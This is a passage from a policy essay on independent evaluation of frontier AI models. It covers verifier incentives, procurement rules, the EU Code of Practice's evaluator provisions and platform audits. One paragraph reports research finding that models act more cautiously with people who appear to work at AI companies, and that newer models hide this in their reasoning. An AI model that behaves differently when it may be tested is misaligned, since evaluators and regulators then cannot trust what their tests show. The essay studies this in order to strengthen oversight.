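Supporters reply that the government can withdraw a lax verifier's licence. Whether this works depends on how likely the verifier is to lose it. Suppose an IVO has four clients who each pay 2 a year. Over five years it will earn 40. If it becomes lenient and attracts a fifth client, it can earn 50, unless the government immediately withdraws its licence and it earns nothing. Leniency pays if

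50 × (1 − *q*) > 40

where *q* is the chance of losing the licence. The IVO therefore has a financial reason to be lenient whenever *q* is below 20%.

A government that waits for a disaster will not reach 20%. If each of the five clients has a 1% chance of causing one during those years, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. The government would have to catch lenient verifiers earlier, by repeating some of their tests or comparing their findings with incidents that developers report.

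SB 813 gives the state good grounds for ending an IVO's designation, including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor records. But each IVO's mandatory annual report to the state covers its methods, governance and funding, and need not include audit results, so an official reading it could not tell if the IVO had passed every company it examined. The November proposal to give regulators unredacted findings would help a great deal.

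Connecticut will have at most five IVOs, so its threat to close one may be no more credible than a threat to close one of the Big Four accounting firms.

AI Frontiers would rely on compulsory insurance instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body that would accredit evaluators as well as pool funding for them. This seems better suited than insurance to rare disasters, given how little insurers will cover, though someone would still have to check that the central body chose good evaluators.

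The regulatory market also depends on whether the government can measure results. Officials can compare verifiers by counting how often a model gives dangerous chemistry advice in secret tests. It is much harder to measure whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation nobody has tested. For risks like this, the government can mainly judge how carefully a verifier worked, which requires the expertise it hoped to leave to private companies.

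### Government contracts as a second reward

A government can also reward testing when it buys AI. If it bought only models that an outsider had tested, a developer would weigh the cost of the audit against the profit from government contracts. With a profit margin of 20%, the developer in the example would need contracts worth more than

22 ÷ 0.20 = 110

or $110 million, to make up for its loss. For an annual audit by a strict auditor, where it loses only 2, contracts worth just over $10 million would do.

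A purchasing rule has a clear advantage over legal protection because it doesn't take compensation from victims, though the government may pay a little more or receive fewer bids. The rule can also influence companies that never win a contract, since they need the audit to bid.

California has started to attach conditions to its AI purchases, but they are much weaker than a requirement for outside testing. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell AI to the state. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) explains that sellers would attest to their own policies and describe them. A developer can do this without letting any outsider test its model.

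The order did not itself change what existing suppliers must do. It lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reconsider existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). SB 813 gives audited developers no preference in state contracts either. California therefore has a system for approving auditors but does not require developers to be audited in order to sell to the state.

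Once the state has designated some independent verification organizations (IVOs), it could tie its purchasing to verification. For example, it could require an outside test for any model that helps decide who receives benefits or that runs with access to state computer systems. The test would have to cover the version the state is buying, with the same tools and permissions. Starting with these contracts would let small suppliers of low-risk software bid without an audit they could not afford.

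## The European Union's rule on independent evaluation before release

A developer can still sell AI to California without letting an outsider test it, but the European Union expects more from the companies that build the most capable models. Many of them have signed a voluntary code in which they promise to let outsiders evaluate these models before release. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine companies that break the underlying law, the AI Act. But the promise is voluntary, and a developer doesn't have to keep it if it looks for a qualified evaluator and doesn't find one.

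### What the AI Act requires and what the Code of Practice adds

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. It places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts the number of affected companies at 5 to 15 worldwide.

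Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The article does not require any outside testing. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, so a developer could argue that testing by its own staff is enough.

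The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the AI Act's general duties into ten detailed commitments, which include outside evaluation. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means.

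The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing makes a company's dealings with its regulator easier, but it does not protect the company from enforcement.

The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum is $150 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

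### What signatories promise their evaluators

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate it for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The signatory must add any others it identifies.

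Evaluators should get "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, past test results, computing power and help from engineers. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most risks and methods. The developer may not store or analyse what the evaluators type, or the model's replies, without the evaluators' permission.

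The evaluators cannot stop a release. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself. It must then tell the AI Office in writing whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision, and send their reports where confidentiality allows. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and it can fine the developer.

Another gap is that the Code calls only for lighter tests while a model is in development, and these tests need not involve outsiders. Like a rule that applies only at release, the Code therefore does little about models that a company uses only internally.

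After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. They may not sue these evaluators or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These protections give the researchers they cover much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The developer still selects the evaluators but must publish its criteria.

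Twenty business days are four weeks. If the invented developer from the first section had to hold back its release for all of that time, its costs (in millions of dollars) would be

2 + (4 × 10) + (0.10 × 50) = 47

and with a benefit of 15 it would lose 32. But the Code also requires the developer's own evaluations before release. If the outsiders work during the same weeks, they may delay the release by only a few days, and the developer comes out about even.

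### A model like one already judged safe

A signatory needs no outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has little extra to do for them.

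Suppose a developer has put its largest model through the full process, and the AI Office has received the report. It now wants to release a medium-sized model. It has to show three things for each risk: that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference in design or safeguards makes it materially more dangerous. With invented scores, the results are:

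| Benchmark | Large model | Medium model | Outside evaluation of the medium model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 60 | 52 | Not needed, if the other conditions hold |
| Cyberattacks | 45 | 49 | Needed, unless the increase is too minor to matter |

The medium model does better on the cyber benchmark because the developer trained it mainly to write software. It therefore needs an outside evaluator for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

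This exception is sensible because it saves the developer money and lets evaluators spend their time on the model most likely to be dangerous. If the developer releases four models a year and each full evaluation costs 47, it would pay 188 without the exception. If three of the models are smaller relatives of the fourth and qualify on every risk, it pays 47.

However, the developer makes the comparison itself, and benchmarks mostly measure ability. A smaller model might be less able to write a virus but more likely to deceive its user. Under the Code, the developer should consider such tendencies, but only known differences count, and outside evaluators might have discovered others.

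A reference model also does not need to have had an outside evaluation itself. Any model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can be a reference model if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception matters less over time, because few new frontier models score as low as a model from early 2025. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

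### A developer that cannot find an evaluator

The other exception applies when a signatory fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June and needs an outside evaluator to test whether it can manipulate people on a large scale. It publishes a call for evaluators on 1 March and closes it four weeks later. Three groups apply: one has no secure computers, another has never evaluated a model, and the third is qualified but busy until July. The developer notifies the applicants promptly, records that it found no suitable evaluator, and goes ahead with its own tests.

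It still has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Say that it scores manipulation from 0 to 100 and treats anything below 50 as acceptable. Its own tests give 42, and with outside evaluation it would have added a safety margin of 5. If it doubles the margin to 10, the result is

42 + 10 = 52

and it must add safeguards or postpone the release. If it raises the margin only to 7, the result is 49 and the model goes on sale. The Code doesn't say how much wider the margin should be, so the developer can probably choose a number that suits its schedule.

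The exception also rewards developers for failing to find an evaluator, because a developer that would lose 32 on an outside evaluation avoids this loss if nobody suitable applies. It could make that more likely by offering a low fee, choosing a busy month or describing the job so narrowly that few groups qualify. The Code requires adequate access and resources for evaluators, but the appendix sets no minimum fee and is unclear about whether a developer must wait a month for a good evaluator who is busy.

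Without some exception, though, a shortage of evaluators could create a queue like the one for medical device certificates. A better rule might let a developer release a model without an independent evaluation only if it had offered evaluators a reasonable fee and a choice of dates, and require it to have the evaluation done soon after release.

### How many evaluators the rule would need

A rough calculation suggests that the Code needs fewer people than one might expect. Suppose that ten companies each release three models a year that require full evaluation, and that each model needs a separate team for each of the four risks. That makes

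10 × 3 × 4 = 120

evaluations. If a team has four people and works for 20 business days, the total is 9,600 working days, or about 44 people working full time. Allowing as much time again for preparation and writing brings it to fewer than 100.

These figures are invented. Companies also tend to release models at the same time as their rivals, so the busiest months would need more people. But Europe could train or attract a hundred people within a few years. Finding people with the right combination of skills is harder.

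Under the Code, outside evaluators should have significant expertise in the particular risk, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. Many people understand dangerous pathogens or can test a language model, but few can do both. A team of virologists and engineers can combine these skills if its members understand each other well enough to design a useful test. Evaluators for manipulation are probably the hardest to find, because a good evaluation may need experiments on human volunteers as well as tests of the model.

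Another scarce skill is noticing when a model behaves differently for its testers. Transluce reported in August 2026 that models adapt to the person they think they are talking to (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned the person's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

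Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would require even more. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit a role they don't understand. This seems right for an audit of a whole company, but a four-week test of whether a model can help with biological weapons doesn't need such a broad team. Its evaluators need to understand the weapons and the model but not, say, how the company buys its training data.

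Jefferson Public Radio reports that guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects evaluators may need to understand. The Code's four fixed risks cover much less, which makes it easier to find qualified evaluators but leaves many ordinary harms unexamined unless the developer identifies them as systemic.

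A rule requiring outside evaluation can attract new evaluators if it guarantees them steady work. In Gujarat, a fixed and adequate fee attracted more auditors than the experiment needed. The Code gives evaluators a weaker guarantee, because a group that hires five specialists can't be sure developers will use them, and a developer that finds no evaluator faces few consequences. The Code also requires evaluators to have experience, which new groups struggle to get because it comes mainly from being chosen by developers. Developers could help by letting new groups work alongside established ones.

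The rule currently gives developers a reason to look for independent evaluators, but excuses them if they can't find any. Publishing each time a developer is excused would show new evaluators where the demand is, and which companies fail to find an evaluator year after year.

### Who has signed and what the public can see

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

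A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act, but it can try to persuade the Commission that testing by its own staff is enough. Even so, the Code may influence companies that have not signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the Code's terms to assess eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether signatories keep their promise. Signatories send the full report on each model to the AI Office. They publish a summary only where one is needed to reduce risk, and don't have to publish one for a "similarly safe" model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A reader who finds no mention of an outside evaluator therefore can't tell whether the developer used an exception, or which one.

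Developers' published accounts of outside evaluation suggest that the main weakness is how little time evaluators get. Soon after Anthropic signed the Code, two outside groups had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the time the Code considers appropriate. This doesn't prove a breach, since the Code gives 20 days only as an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

The later agreements for embedded evaluators generally allow more time than the Code suggests, but none of them covers all four risks. A developer can therefore have excellent evaluators for loss of control and still need someone to test for biological weapons risks.

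The Code lists three qualifications for outside evaluators: expertise, secure handling of information and a promise of confidentiality. None of these limits an evaluator's other business with the developer, so the Code addresses conflicts of interest only through the word "independent". The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes more definite conditions, under which evaluators are not owned or governed by frontier companies, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The AI Office could adopt these conditions as guidance without changing the Act.

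### The Commission's power to test models itself

The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to RGPD's *Article 92*, an unofficial copy of the provision, it may do this to check whether a company complies when documents are not enough to tell, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

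Two weeks before these powers began, the European Commission adopted detailed rules for using them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the company's employees have. Its experts could see the architecture of Anthropic's models, which METR cannot. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the experts are testing, so the developer can't learn the questions and train its next model to pass.

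The developer does not choose these experts, though it may object to them if they lack independence or expertise. This is much closer to Gujarat's reformed system than to the Code, under which the developer appoints its own evaluators. But Gujarat's plants had an audit every year, while the Commission decides when to investigate.

When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and any contracts with the developer or any other AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but makes the shortage worse. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all work with frontier developers, so their most experienced people may be the hardest to appoint. However, the rule does not automatically exclude anyone. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly, and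 it may keep a standing list of experts to avoid a new search each time.

That list could help close the gap in the Code. If a developer reports that it found nobody to test for manipulation, the AI Office could ask whether it approached the groups on the list. If none of them was available, the Commission could investigate the risk with its own experts. A developer that expected this scrutiny would gain much less from a half-hearted search.

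The EU does not generally require models to be approved before release, but in an emergency the Commission can keep a particular model off the market. It can order this and other interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if it has evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage and of an apparent breach of the Act.

The speaker in the FAR.AI talk expected the AI Office to enforce the rules gradually, concentrating on some areas first. That would be reasonable for a new regulator. Outside evaluation is a good place to start because officials can check whether it happened more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

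### Lessons from the audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether the company has met its duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates and explaining why it removed a post.

Each platform chooses its own auditor. The auditor can't sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, serve it for more than ten years in a row, or charge a fee that depends on the result. These conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than anything in the Code's list of qualifications, but the auditor still depends on the platform for next year's work.

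Companies published the first reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits. EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Wikipedia hired a smaller specialist, Holistic AI. The auditors passed the platforms on many duties and failed them on others, so choosing and paying the auditor did not guarantee a clean report. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which were often the ones that mattered most to the public.

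The overall verdicts were less informative than they looked, because a single failed duty makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose an auditor checks 30 duties and a careful platform has a 5% chance of failing each. The chance that it fails at least one is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

so most careful platforms would get the same overall verdict as a reckless one. A reader has to look at the individual findings. An AI evaluation that covers four risks should likewise report each one separately.

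Critics also objected that auditors often measured platforms against standards the companies had helped to define, and looked more at whether a process existed than at whether it protected users. An auditor could confirm that a platform had written a risk assessment without evaluating its quality. The same problem could arise when AI developers set their own danger thresholds. The Code's evaluators, however, test the model directly, so they can find dangers that the company's documents never mention.

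The public does learn more from the platform audits than it does under the Code. A company that receives anything less than a fully positive opinion must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, explaining what it will do or why it disagrees. It must later publish the audit report and its response, with some redactions. If AI developers had to publish similar documents, outsiders could see when a developer had overruled its evaluators.

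### What the leaders' joint statement commits them to

The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, organised a joint statement that 22 political leaders issued on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the text and the original signatories. They came from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Jefferson Public Radio reports that support later grew to nearly 30 countries, according to Finland's foreign ministry. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among the first signatories.

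The statement calls on companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. It calls on governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification.

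The statement is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no testing regime and no UN agency. Although the statement uses the word "mandatory", it addresses that demand to companies, and signatories don't commit to passing laws that require anything of developers in their own countries.

In November, nine states, now including Britain, France and Japan, signed a follow-up, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), this time with nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could make different evaluators' work much easier to compare.

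The companies promised less on outside evaluation than the September statement called for. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer that already invites evaluators for a few days could say it has kept this promise. The Code is stricter because it suggests how long evaluation should last, describes the access evaluators should have, and limits the excuses developers can make.

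Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on as before. He would rather governments enforced existing European law and threatened executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Governments could do both, and countries without any AI law may benefit from shared standards. But his point applies especially to von der Leyen's signature, because the Commission she leads can already send its own experts to examine a model.
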